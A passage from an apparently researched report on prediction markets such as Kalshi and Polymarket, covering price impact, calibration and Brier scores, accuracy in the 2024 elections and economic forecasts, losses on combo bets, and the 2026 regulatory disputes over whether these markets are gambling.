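| 31¢ | 2¢ | −2¢ | 4¢ |

A large average difference suggests that takers know something that market makers don't. If the midpoint usually returns to 29 cents, the trades probably contained little information. Qin and Yang analysed 6,223 Polymarket markets and found that, in the median market, about 45% of the price movement after a trade was permanent. But a permanent movement isn't necessarily towards the truth, as the Manifold experiment shows.

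Moving the price costs more in a deeper market, as Manifold's pricing formula shows. The site holds a reserve of YES and NO shares, and each purchase must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged. With 1,000 of each, the price is 50% and raising it to 55% costs about 106 units of currency. With 10,000 of each, it costs about 1,055. The cost depends on the current reserve, regardless of past trading volume.

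Dubach measured the first ten price levels in Polymarket markets and found that the best level typically held only 14% of the contracts on offer. Markets with more volume had more depth in the order book, but not in proportion. After adjusting for subject, duration and price, Dubach's estimates imply that a market with twice the volume had about a third more depth.

The size of the spread relative to the price also matters. In Dubach's sample, the typical spread was about 4% of the price for contracts near 50 cents, or about 2 cents. For contracts below 10 cents, it was about 18%. On a 5-cent contract that is less than a cent, but it is a large cost for someone trying to profit from a small mispricing.

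Price impact combines depth with the market's response to information, but it is difficult to measure because researchers need to know whether the taker in each trade was buying or selling. Dubach found that inferring this from Polymarket's public order-book updates was right only about 59% of the time, little better than chance. Using the inferred directions reversed the sign of the estimated impact in 60% of the markets compared in one week and 43% in another. Reliable estimates require the blockchain records, which identify the taker. Even with those records, Qin and Yang's estimates over time were mostly negative, which would mean that buying lowered the price. They suggest that prices moving towards settlement distort the calculation.

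These measures describe how a price responds to orders, not whether the price is accurate. A deep order book limits how far a manipulator's orders move the price, but it also limits the effect of orders from someone with real information. In Kyle's example, the market with twice the depth ends up with the same uncertainty about the true value.

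## How accurate are prediction markets as forecasts?

Prediction markets forecast well on the questions that researchers have studied most. Their prices predicted the 2024 US presidential race better than the leading poll-based models did, and their forecasts of US inflation, unemployment and interest rates are about as good as professional ones. But one election is weak evidence, and researchers have much less evidence on rare events, small markets and questions that take months to settle.

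### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster can do well on calibration and badly on the Brier score, or the reverse. Suppose Una and Vic forecast the same ten events, and five of them happen. Una gives every event a 50% chance. Vic gives 80% to the five that happen and 20% to the five that don't.

Una is perfectly calibrated because half of the events she put at 50% happened, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which events are more likely. Vic is badly calibrated because every event he put at 80% happened. His forecasts are still far more useful, and his Brier score is much better (lower).

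A standard formula splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events assigned that probability happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency, here 50%. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, so it depends only on the events.

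| | Una | Vic |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.04 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.04 |

One election cannot test calibration, because it has only one outcome. If a market gives a candidate a 60% chance and she wins, the true chance could have been 60%, 90% or 30%. A single election can be given a Brier score, but luck has a large effect on it. In an evenly matched race, the correct forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whoever wins. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the candidate wins and 0.36 if she loses, so it beats the correct forecast half the time.

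When two forecasters give similar probabilities, it takes a very long time to show which is more accurate. If the true chance were 57% in every election, a forecaster who always said 57% would need about 800 independent elections to lead one who always said 50% by twice the standard error of the lead.

### The 2024 US elections

The most detailed comparison of markets with models is the October 2026 working paper by Crane and Strumpf. For the national race, they averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores from 7 October to 5 November 2024. Four markets without tight limits on stakes (Polymarket, Kalshi, the British betting exchange Betfair and a consensus of UK bookmakers) scored between 0.166 and 0.185. The poll-based models from Silver Bulletin, FiveThirtyEight and The Economist scored between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, which limited stakes to $850 per contract, scored 0.219.

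These scores mostly show how strongly each forecaster favoured Trump. If Harris had won, the squared gap on each day would have been *p*² instead of (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability given to Trump. That adds 2*p* − 1 to the score:

| Forecaster | Average chance for Trump | Actual Brier score | Score if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | about 0.36 |
| Kalshi | 57.1% | 0.185 | about 0.33 |
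| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | about 0.28 |
| Three models | 50–51% | 0.241–0.252 | about 0.25–0.26 |

The ranking would have been reversed. The markets may have favoured Trump because their traders had better information, but the national result alone is not enough to tell that apart from luck.

Crane and Strumpf also scored the state and congressional races:

| | 7 battleground states | All 56 state and district presidential contests | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
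|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 0.182 | 0.041 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| The Economist | 0.213 | 0.046 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.230 | 0.053 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

Kalshi scored better than both models in all seven battleground states, but these results are not independent because the states tend to swing together. Trump won all seven, so any forecaster who leaned further towards him everywhere would have scored better in each. The Senate races are a better test because each party won some of the close ones, and there Kalshi's lead over FiveThirtyEight was only 0.004. Polymarket's scores were similar to Kalshi's in the states and the Senate. In nine races for governor, which neither model covered, Kalshi scored 0.100 and Polymarket 0.108.

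A second test measures how much a hypothetical trader who believed a model would have made or lost on Kalshi. Each day, she buys one contract on whichever side has a higher probability in the model than in the market. In the national race, she would have lost between 92 cents and $1 per dollar staked, depending on the model. The models' probabilities for Harris were nearly always above the market price, so the trader bought Harris and lost when Trump won. This result therefore adds little to the Brier scores. In the Senate races, she would have done somewhere between losing 7 cents and gaining 5 cents per dollar.

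Kalshi's lead over FiveThirtyEight did not extend to the House. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 districts six days before the election, and they drew only $236,000. Its score of 0.241 was barely better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would earn, and it beat FiveThirtyEight in only four districts. FiveThirtyEight also did better on which party would control the House, scoring 0.233 to Kalshi's 0.264, though Kalshi's contract on that question drew $424,000. Crane and Strumpf suspect that traders had too little reason to do research with so little money in the markets, but accept that the sample is too small to rule out chance.

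Kalshi supplied the trader records for this study and has an interest in the result. The accuracy scores are easier to check than the findings about traders, because checking them requires only prices, published forecasts and election results. The scores cover only the last month of the campaign, when forecasts of every kind are most accurate.

### Who set Kalshi's price

Kalshi's election traders did not resemble the electorate. About 86% were men and half were under 30. Weighted by volume, they lived in areas where only 28% of voters chose Trump, so a market that reflected its traders' local politics would have leaned towards Harris.

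Traders with more than 100 trades were about 5% of users but produced 93% of volume. Among them, Crane and Strumpf found no significant link between the politics of a trader's home area and the side the trader bet on. But among casual traders, with ten trades or fewer, those living in an area 10 percentage points more Republican placed about 5 points more of their money on Republican positions.

Most of the heavy traders' volume came from those who held both sides of a contract, which is typical of market making. This supports the marginal-trader hypothesis from earlier research on the Iowa markets, that a small group of active traders sets the price even when the average participant is biased.

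These traders could have copied the price from other venues, so the records do not show that they worked it out themselves. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the same election and attributed nearly 85% of price discovery (the first appearance of new information in a price) to Polymarket and Betfair. The markets that beat the models were therefore not independent forecasts.

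### A less favourable study of the same election

In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Roughly, a market did better than chance if it priced an event that happened above 50 cents, or one that didn't happen below 50 cents.

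The ranking is almost the opposite of Crane and Strumpf's, mainly because the two studies measure accuracy differently. A price of 53 cents on the winner passes Clinton and Huang's test, as does one of 60 cents, but 53 cents gets a worse Brier score. The exchanges also listed different contracts. Polymarket and Kalshi had many niche ones, such as on a candidate's exact winning margin or whether he would say a certain word in a speech, and these were the least accurate. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly once Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of event, though PredictIt was still more accurate than either.

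A pass rate of 67% is not evidence of poor calibration either. If every contract cost 67 cents and every price was correct, 67% of the markets would pass.

The stronger criticism concerns efficiency, which is how well prices reflect all available information. Contracts on the same event had different prices on different exchanges, and their daily price changes were only weakly related. In the national race, prices that rose one day often fell the next, which suggests that traders overreacted to news. The prices of Trump and Harris contracts did not add up to $1 on 62 of the 65 days before the election, and these gaps were most common in the final two weeks, when trading was heaviest.

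Some of these gaps may have been too small to exploit after fees, but fees do not explain why prices on different exchanges moved differently from day to day. If Trump's chance of winning is priced at 60% on Polymarket and 57% on Kalshi, at least one price is wrong, though both may be better forecasts than a model's 50%.

### Other elections

Over the longer record, markets have forecast better than polls, but not consistently better than models. Crane and Strumpf cite earlier research finding that New York's betting markets favoured the eventual winner in all but one presidential election from 1884 to 1940. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with polls for the five elections from 1988 to 2004 and found that the market was usually closer to the final result. Tangle's *Lessons from the election you could bet on* uses this research to argue that markets are the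 better forecasting method.

Polls are a weak benchmark, however, because they measure current voting intentions. A candidate with 52% support in a poll may have a 90% chance of winning if the election is tomorrow and a 60% chance if it is a year away. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Polymarket predicted the 2024 race better than polls did, especially in swing states. The paper compared Polymarket with polling averages, so its result does not show that Polymarket beat a model that turns polls into probabilities.

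Markets have also done badly in some elections. The day before the 2016 election, PredictIt put Trump's chance of winning at 22%. In the 2022 midterms, FiveThirtyEight's model was more accurate than PredictIt, Polymarket and Manifold, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*. There are too few national elections to compare to tell whether markets have a lasting advantage over good models.

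### Economic data and interest rates

Economic statistics come out every month, so forecasters can build a record much faster than they can with elections. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's prices with the main professional forecasts.

Kalshi lists several contracts on each release, with different thresholds, and their prices together give a probability for each range of outcomes. Suppose a contract on monthly inflation above 0.2% costs 80 cents and one on inflation above 0.3% costs 30 cents. The chance of a figure above 0.2% but no higher than 0.3% is 80 − 30 = 50%. Diercks and colleagues took the median or the most likely value of this distribution as Kalshi's forecast.

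| Forecast | Compared with | Result for Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Headline consumer price inflation | Bloomberg consensus | Significantly better |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | Bloomberg consensus | About the same |
| Unemployment rate | Bloomberg consensus | About the same |
| Federal Reserve's interest rate, 150 days ahead | New York Fed's survey of market professionals | About the same |
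| Federal Reserve's interest rate, one day ahead | Interest-rate futures | Significantly better |

Kalshi's forecast of the interest rate was correct on the day before every Federal Reserve meeting since 2022. That is only about 30 meetings, and the Fed often signals its decisions in advance. Forecasting the rate 150 days ahead is harder, and at that range Kalshi only matched professional forecasters.

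Kalshi's clearest advantage over the New York Fed's survey is that its forecasts change continuously, while the survey runs about every six weeks. In mid-2025, for example, the price of a July rate cut rose to 25 cents after two Federal Reserve governors spoke, then fell after a stronger-than-expected jobs report. A survey taken before the speeches would have missed both changes.

An earlier market gave similar results. For a few years in the 2000s, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank ran auctions of "economic derivatives", contracts on upcoming economic data. *Wisdom of Crowds Rise of Prediction Markets* (2026) quotes the economists Gürkaynak and Wolfers, who found these forecasts "remarkably well calibrated" and "a modest improvement" on surveys. Two markets about two decades apart have therefore matched or slightly beaten professional forecasts, which is stronger evidence of accuracy than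 success in predicting any single election.

### Calibration by subject and time to settlement

Testing calibration takes thousands of contracts. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject and time to settlement, Le estimated how to convert a price into the probability that best fits the outcomes:

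actual odds = *A* × (odds implied by the price)*ᵇ*.

If *A* and *b* are both 1, the prices are calibrated. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so favourites are too cheap and long shots too expensive. If *b* is below 1, prices are too extreme. These are Le's estimates of *b* for Kalshi:

| Subject | Under 1 hour before settlement | 12–24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
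| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

A political contract at 70 cents has implied odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1. With *b* at 1.83 and *A* at 1, the actual odds are 2.33 to the power 1.83, or about 4.7 to 1, which is an 83% chance of paying out. A sports contract at the same price and the same time before settlement has about a 71% chance.

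The discount for waiting pushes prices towards 50 cents, but it is too small to explain the gap in politics. At 4% a year, a week's interest on $1 is less than a tenth of a cent, while the gap is 13 cents. Le suggests committed traders on both sides keep political prices from moving far enough, but the data do not identify the cause.

Politics had the worst calibration of the six subjects and also the best Brier score:

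| Kalshi | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.119 |
| Sport | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.185 |

Political prices separated likely events from unlikely ones well but were too close to 50%. Correcting this miscalibration completely would lower their Brier score from 0.119 to about 0.095. Sports prices were almost perfectly calibrated but had a worse (higher) score, partly because match results are often hard to predict.

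On Kalshi, large political trades were at less well-calibrated prices than small ones. The estimate of *b* was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. Standard theory predicts the opposite, because people with private information should want to trade more. The difference was not robust on Polymarket, so it may come from something particular to Kalshi.

These estimates are less precise than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades can depend on the same result. Kalshi's political data cover only about 850 separate events, many of them related. When Le allowed for this dependence, the standard errors grew about fiftyfold, and roughly half the variation in *b* across subjects, times and trade sizes turned out to be noise. The finding about politics still held, and it also appeared on Polymarket, where *b* averaged 1.45.

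### How large is the favourite–longshot bias?

When *b* is above 1, prices show the favourite–longshot bias. Studies of Polymarket agree that the bias exists overall but give very different figures for its size. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated what buyers would have earned by holding their contracts to settlement, and averaged the results in three ways. Qin and Yang published the average gain or loss per contract, which the last row of this table converts into a percentage of the price:

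| Method | Contracts under 10¢ | Contracts at 90¢ or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.4% | +0.8% |
| Every contract listed counts equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | Positive |
| Qin and Yang, every trade counts equally | −4.4% | +0.6% |

The same purchases can show an average loss or an average gain, depending on whether each contract or each event counts equally, because some events have many contracts. Suppose one election has 20 outsiders at 5 cents each, all of whom lose, and an unrelated 5-cent contract wins. The 20 losers return −100% each and the winner returns +1,900%. The average is about −5% if each contract counts equally and +900% if each event counts equally. On Polymarket, long shots did worse in events with many contracts and in events where people spent the most on them.

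Rare wins also make these averages uncertain. The loss of 19.4% is the largest estimate, but its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

The bias looks larger as a percentage of money spent than as an error in probability. A buyer who loses 19% on 5-cent contracts loses about 1 cent per contract, so events priced at 5% happen about 4% of the time. The price is a fairly good forecast even though the contracts are a poor investment. In Qin and Yang's data, the average gap between price and payout was less than 1 cent in every price range.

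The bias also varies by subject. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found it in politics and crypto but not in sport, where long shots made money on average. Le also found sports prices close to calibrated in the last week before settlement. The two studies agree less on crypto, perhaps because Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents.

For Kalshi, the main study is *Makers and Takers* by Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, first published in 2025. They also found a favourite–longshot bias, and modelled how the bias differs between makers and takers. Diercks and colleagues summarise the study as showing that Kalshi's markets give valuable forecasts for nearly all kinds of event. These findings are compatible, because prices can be informative even when cheap contracts are a bad purchase.

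### Asking forecasters directly

A prediction poll is an alternative to a market for combining many people's judgements. The organiser asks forecasters for their probabilities and combines the answers. This differs from an election poll, in which people say how they will vote rather than what they think will happen.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament to markets or prediction polls. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But polls of forecasters working in teams did better than the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50%. This last step corrects for forecasts being too close to 50%, the same fault that Le found in political prices.

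The random assignment makes this a better test than comparing forecasts of different questions. However, the traders competed for a place in a ranking, and people who risk their own money may behave differently.

A follow-up, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), again compared markets with team polls and found no significant difference in accuracy. The choice of participants mattered more, since small groups of proven forecasters did better than larger crowds under both methods. Markets in which a formula quoted the prices were also more accurate than those with an order book, especially on questions with little activity. In a quiet order book, someone with useful information may find nobody to trade with, whereas a formula always offers a price. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so this could be a weakness in their smaller markets.

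### Rare events, distant events and small markets

Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate one month before settlement, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. Fan and colleagues point out that 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets settle as NO. A forecaster who always answered "no" would therefore be right 74% of the time.

Researchers examined 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen, such as military strikes. One day before the first public report, the price was at least 50 cents for only 56% of them. For 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, the price favoured the actual outcome every time. Central banks announce the dates of their decisions in advance, while traders in the geopolitical markets had to judge both whether an event would happen and when. Only about an eighth of the information in the geopolitical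 prices concerned timing.

The 56% is consistent with well-calibrated prices. If traders correctly give each of 100 possible attacks a 30% chance, about 30 will happen, and none will have had a price above 50 cents. But someone who prepares for an attack only when the price is above 50 cents will be unprepared for many of them.

Le found that prices more than a month before settlement were too close to 50 cents in every subject except entertainment. These estimates group contracts that settle in five weeks with ones that settle in two years, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of very long forecasts.

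Evidence on small markets is also limited and hard to interpret. Kalshi's two main presidential contracts drew about 700 times as much money as its 24 House contracts combined, and did much better against the models. But the presidential contracts had also been open longer and covered a race that far more people were following, and their traders could copy prices from other exchanges, so the difference in volume may not explain the difference in accuracy. After adjusting for the type of event across more than 2,500 markets, Clinton and Huang found that those with more trading were not more accurate.

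Most trading may add little to accuracy, even in a market that forecasts well. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, researchers describe their study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts. They found that about 3% of the accounts made persistent profits and were mostly responsible for bringing prices into line with new information. The other accounts produced most of the volume but did not make prices more accurate.

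## Are these markets used mainly for forecasting or for speculation?

People trade on Kalshi and Polymarket mainly to speculate, and on Kalshi they speculate mostly on sport. The prices can still be good forecasts. Le found that the prices of Kalshi's sports contracts, which are mostly bets, were almost perfectly calibrated. Volume doesn't measure how many people use the forecasts, because someone who reads a price without trading adds nothing to it. Futurism reports that Kalshi supplies its prices to CNN's broadcasts and that Polymarket has a similar partnership with Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*.

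### Trading by subject

Pew Research Center breaks down notional volume from July 2024 to April 2026:

| Subject | Kalshi | Polymarket International |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 80% | 39% |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% |
| Politics | 4% | 32% |
| Everything else | 9% | about 10% |

Politics has since become a smaller share of trading on Polymarket. TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of blockchain records, finds that election markets supplied 77% of the cash traded in the last month before the 2024 election, but only 3.4% in the same month of 2026. Daily trading on the 2026 elections still grew 6.6-fold during that month, to $21.2 million the day before the vote.

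Radde counts $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 elections across Kalshi and Polymarket, less than a third of the 2024 figure. Midterms attract less attention than presidential races, and traders had already put roughly $3 billion into contracts on the 2028 elections. Even so, sports trading is now far larger than election trading. O'Boyle (2026) reports in *Kalshi Makes $430 Million In Fees During World Cup* that Kalshi alone had $53.5 billion of volume during the football World Cup.

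### Do combos count as sport?

At a Brookings Institution event in May 2026, Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, disputed the common claim that sport makes up 90% of the exchange's volume. Heaslip said the share was falling and was most recently "something like 70%".

The Event Horizon's *Is Sports Now Only 70% Of Kalshi's Volume?* replied with figures for the 30 days to 12 May. Contracts on single sports events made up 61% of Kalshi's volume and combos another 26%, a total of 87%. Combos can include cryptocurrency contracts, but the overwhelming majority are on sport.

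The 87% figure is the better one, because a combo of six football results is a bet on football. If combos did not count as sport, the sports share would fall whenever customers switched from single games to combos. On the September weekend when Ramsey and Gouker put combos at 61% of Kalshi's volume, that method would have capped sport's share at 39%, even though the new football season was driving the record. Pew's figures avoid this problem because its data supplier assigns combos to subjects.

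Counting cash instead of notional volume changes the split between combos and single sports contracts much more than it changes sport's total share. In May, combos accounted for about 7% of takers' cash. If average prices in the remaining contracts were similar across subjects, single sports contracts accounted for about 77%, which brings sport's total to about 84% of cash, compared with 87% of notional volume.

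### What combo buyers lose

Estimates of losses on Kalshi's combos range from 8 to 35 cents per dollar staked, mainly because they cover different traders. The highest estimate comes from the trade publication Gambling Insider, which examined about 4.6 million combo markets that settled between 14 and 27 July 2026. According to ON360's *Kalshi Parlay Bettors Losing Far More Than Headline $294M Figure Suggests* (2026), takers who bought YES staked $226 million and lost $79 million before fees.

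Most of that loss came from the World Cup final. Buyers lost 86 cents per dollar on the final and 16.6 cents per dollar over the other 13 days. These rates imply that they staked about $60 million on the final and lost about $51 million. The 16.6 cents is therefore a better guide to the usual loss, though two weeks is a short period for judging bets that rarely win.

The sample also includes takers who bought NO, which most customers cannot do. These NO buyers staked $204 million and gained $43 million. The two groups together lost 8.4 cents per dollar, which understates the YES buyers' rate of loss.

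Bloomberg estimated that retail customers had lost $294 million on combos since the start of 2026, excluding fees, according to Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Beginning to Mirror the Retail Economics* (2026). That is about 9 cents per dollar. Gambling Insider reproduced this widely quoted estimate but objects that it combines the losses of recreational buyers with the gains of more sophisticated traders.

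| Kalshi combos | Trades covered | Loss per $1 before fees | Loss per $1 after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2026 | Takers | about 10¢ | 15¢ |
| 14–27 July 2026 | Takers buying YES | 35¢ | about 40¢ |
| The same, without the World Cup final | Takers buying YES | 16.6¢ | about 21–22¢ |
| 14–27 July 2026 | All takers | 8.4¢ | – |
| September 2025–early November 2026 | Probably all takers | 8.6¢ | 14.2¢ |

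The first row uses Sports Illustrated's figures of $117 million in losses, including at least $35 million in fees, on about $800 million of stakes. The last row uses EconoTimes's estimates of $609 million in losses and a separate $400 million in fees on $7.1 billion of wagers. The loss rate before fees in that row is close to the combined rate in July, so the $7.1 billion may include NO-side stakes. If it does, buyers staked less than $7.1 billion, and the earlier estimate of growth in combo betting is too high. The after-fee figures for July assume fees of 4 to 6 cents per dollar, the range implied by these two sources.

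State filings in New Jersey and Maryland show that sportsbooks keep about 19 to 21 cents of each dollar staked on parlays. After fees, combo buyers in the July sample therefore did about as badly as sportsbook parlay bettors or slightly worse, even excluding the World Cup final. Both products cost more than single bets, on which sportsbooks keep about 5 cents per dollar, according to Legal Sports Report (2026).

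### Who gains and loses on other contracts

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) calculated returns on Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, before combos existed. After fees, takers lost 31.5% on the average contract, and makers, who paid no fees at the time, lost 9.6%.

These averages count every contract equally, so they exaggerate how much money people lost. Suppose a YES contract costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time. Its buyers lose 40% on average, while those who paid 95 cents for the matching NO gain about 2%. The average of the two returns is a 19% loss, even though the two sides together lost nothing before fees. The losses in the study came mainly from cheap contracts. Buyers lost over 60% on those priced at 10 cents or less, while makers who bought at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%.

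The losses look much smaller when every dollar counts equally. *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, estimates that takers lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and mid-May 2026. Sport accounted for $371.6 million, and a category made up mostly of combos for just over $100 million. The total is about 1.8% of the $32 billion traded, though the institute does not say whether the losses include fees. The loss per dollar bet is higher, because the $32 billion also counts sales by people closing their positions. The institute treats all takers as ordinary users, although some are professionals.

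An exchange can take a smaller share of all the money bet than a sportsbook does and still be worse for many of its customers. The institute cites a study in which the median user lost 8% of the money they staked on prediction markets, compared with 5% at sportsbooks. Futurism reports that the worst-performing quarter of users lost about 28 cents per dollar, compared with 11 cents in traditional betting.

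Crane and Strumpf had account-level data from Kalshi, so they could calculate returns for actual users in the month before the 2024 election. Their figures cover both makers and takers and are net of fees:

| Trades made | Share of users | Return on money traded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | +1.5% |

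People who traded once put most of their money on Kamala Harris, so their average return would have been much better had she won. The pattern still matches evidence from Polymarket, where Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million trades and found that successful traders mostly posted offers, while unsuccessful ones accepted them. The top 1% of users who made money took 76.5% of the profits.

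BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* also reports, from the same study, that 68.8% of users had lost money since 2022. The least successful 95% made 56% of their trades at prices below 10 cents or above 90 cents, compared with 28% for the top 0.1%. Akey and colleagues caution against treating this as proof of skill, because profits can also be concentrated when a few people stake far more than others or when some large bets happen to win.

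Profits from betting on the 2026 midterms were even more concentrated. The top 1% of Polymarket accounts took 91% of them, about $23 million, and more than half of accounts lost money, according to research reported in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

### The case that these are gambling venues

Critics argue that an exchange that makes most of its money from sports bets is a gambling business and its forecasts are a by-product. They point out that Kalshi promotes combos much as sportsbooks promote parlays. Sports Illustrated describes a suggested 18-leg combo for one basketball game that offered $185 for $1. A few thousand customers together lost $48,000 on it.

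*Young Kalshi users have traded an estimated $3.9B on sports* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a warning from a paper published in *Science* in April 2026 that an endless supply of new events removes natural stopping points and could encourage compulsive use. According to the paper, this design "maximizes trading volume rather than forecasting accuracy". The warning does not include an estimate of how many users become addicted.

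The critics are largely right that people use Kalshi mainly to speculate, but this does not show that its forecasts are poor or useless. In the 2024 election market, groups containing 99.8% of users lost money on average, yet the market price predicted the result better than the leading models did. The stronger objection is that most of the forecasts people pay for have little public value. An accurate price on a basketball game helps few people other than bettors, while one on inflation could help a business or a central bank.

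### Does sports betting improve other forecasts?

Defenders of these markets reply that speculators make forecasting possible. In Kyle's model, noise traders' losses pay for informed traders' research, and in practice people who trade for fun also give informed traders someone to trade with. If this benefit carried over from one subject to another, sports betting could improve forecasts of elections and the economy.

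Exchanges now offer forecasts on many more congressional races than in 2024, but with little money behind most of them. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, covers 7,466 congressional markets across Kalshi and both Polymarket venues, compared with 464 comparable ones in 2024. In August 2026, 87% of Polymarket's congressional markets held less than $10,000, and ten wallets produced 17% of those markets' combined volume. Some of these markets will have grown before November, since election trading rises late in a campaign.

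Kalshi's record of correct forecasts on the eve of Federal Reserve meetings also goes back to 2022, before it introduced sports contracts in early 2025. The early forecasts therefore did not need sports liquidity, though it may have improved later ones. A direct test would compare the spreads, depth and accuracy of economic contracts before and after sports contracts were introduced, but none of these studies does so.

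Sports betting probably has only a limited benefit for markets on other subjects, because someone who understands inflation cannot profit from other people's losses on football without also learning to price football. It could still help indirectly, by bringing in customers who later trade on other subjects or by funding the exchange. Kalshi earned $430.4 million in fees during the World Cup, some of which it could spend on less popular markets.

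Even within a subject, more speculation does not always remove mispricing. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe sorted Polymarket contracts into four groups by how much people had already traded in them. The most heavily traded group had the largest gap between returns on long shots and favourites. Before fees, buyers of long shots lost 28.7% and buyers of favourites gained 1.3%. Bürgi and colleagues found the same bias on Kalshi at every level of volume. If long-shot buyers' losses attracted enough competition from informed traders, we would expect the bias to be smaller where those buyers spend the most.

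Some traders earn money through skill. Fan and colleagues studied 13,241 Polymarket accounts that had repeatedly bet on when geopolitical events would happen, and estimated that 1.4% to 3.8% were skilled at it. Forecasts that combined these accounts' trades with the current price were no better than forecasts from the price alone. The trades may have contained no useful information, or the price may have already reflected any information they contained.

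### Fees and hedging

Kalshi's second defence is that, unlike a sportsbook, it operates a neutral marketplace and "does not profit from customer losses", as it said in testimony on a Connecticut bill. Michael Selig, the chair of the CFTC, adds that sportsbooks can remove customers who keep winning. An exchange has less reason to remove successful traders, so they can keep correcting its prices.

The defence applies to the exchange but not to the firms that trade on it, because those firms profit when customers accept bad prices. *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) argues that users often face professional trading firms, which are even more formidable opponents than a traditional house. Kalshi recruits these firms and has a trading affiliate of its own. The exchange does not need customers to lose, but it does need them to keep trading.

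Its third defence is that some customers use the contracts to reduce risk. Officials at Kalshi and Polymarket told Fortune (2026) that election trading is not gambling, and part of the case for it is that people can hedge election risk. The best example so far comes from sport. *A $3m Kalshi Trade Matches Lane Kiffin's Bonus Almost to the Dollar* (Tupikova, 2026) describes five block trades, which are large deals arranged outside the order book, on Louisiana State University's football season. Their payout matched the bonus that the team's coach would receive for winning the national championship. Anyone who had to pay the bonus could use the contracts as insurance, though the matching amounts alone do not identify the buyer.

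Hedging may account for some large trades but is unlikely to explain most of them. The average trade in Pew's sample of Polymarket users was worth $6.50, and few people have a business risk that matches a six-leg combo.

### Regulators, states and courts in 2026

The US legal dispute is over whether a sports contract is a financial derivative, which the CFTC regulates, or a bet, which the states regulate. Selig calls prediction markets and sportsbooks "two separate things" and argues that most people do not use prediction markets for entertainment. This is hard to reconcile with how much of Kalshi's trading is on sport.

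By May, the CFTC had sued Arizona, Connecticut, Illinois, New York and Wisconsin to defend what it considers its exclusive authority. In June it proposed rules that leave elections out of its definition of gaming, so its ban on gaming contracts would not cover election contracts, according to Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

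Many states disagree. Both chambers of Minnesota's legislature approved a bill in May that would make it a felony to host or advertise a prediction market. New York is suing to shut Kalshi down as an unlicensed gambling platform. In July, 44 state attorneys general argued that the CFTC's proposed rules exceed its powers.

The classification also determines who may trade. Most states set a minimum age of 21 for sports betting, while Kalshi accepts customers aged 18 and over. CNN estimated that Kalshi users aged 18 to 21 traded $3.9 billion on sport in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Kalshi replied that this age group accounts for 3.14% of its total volume.

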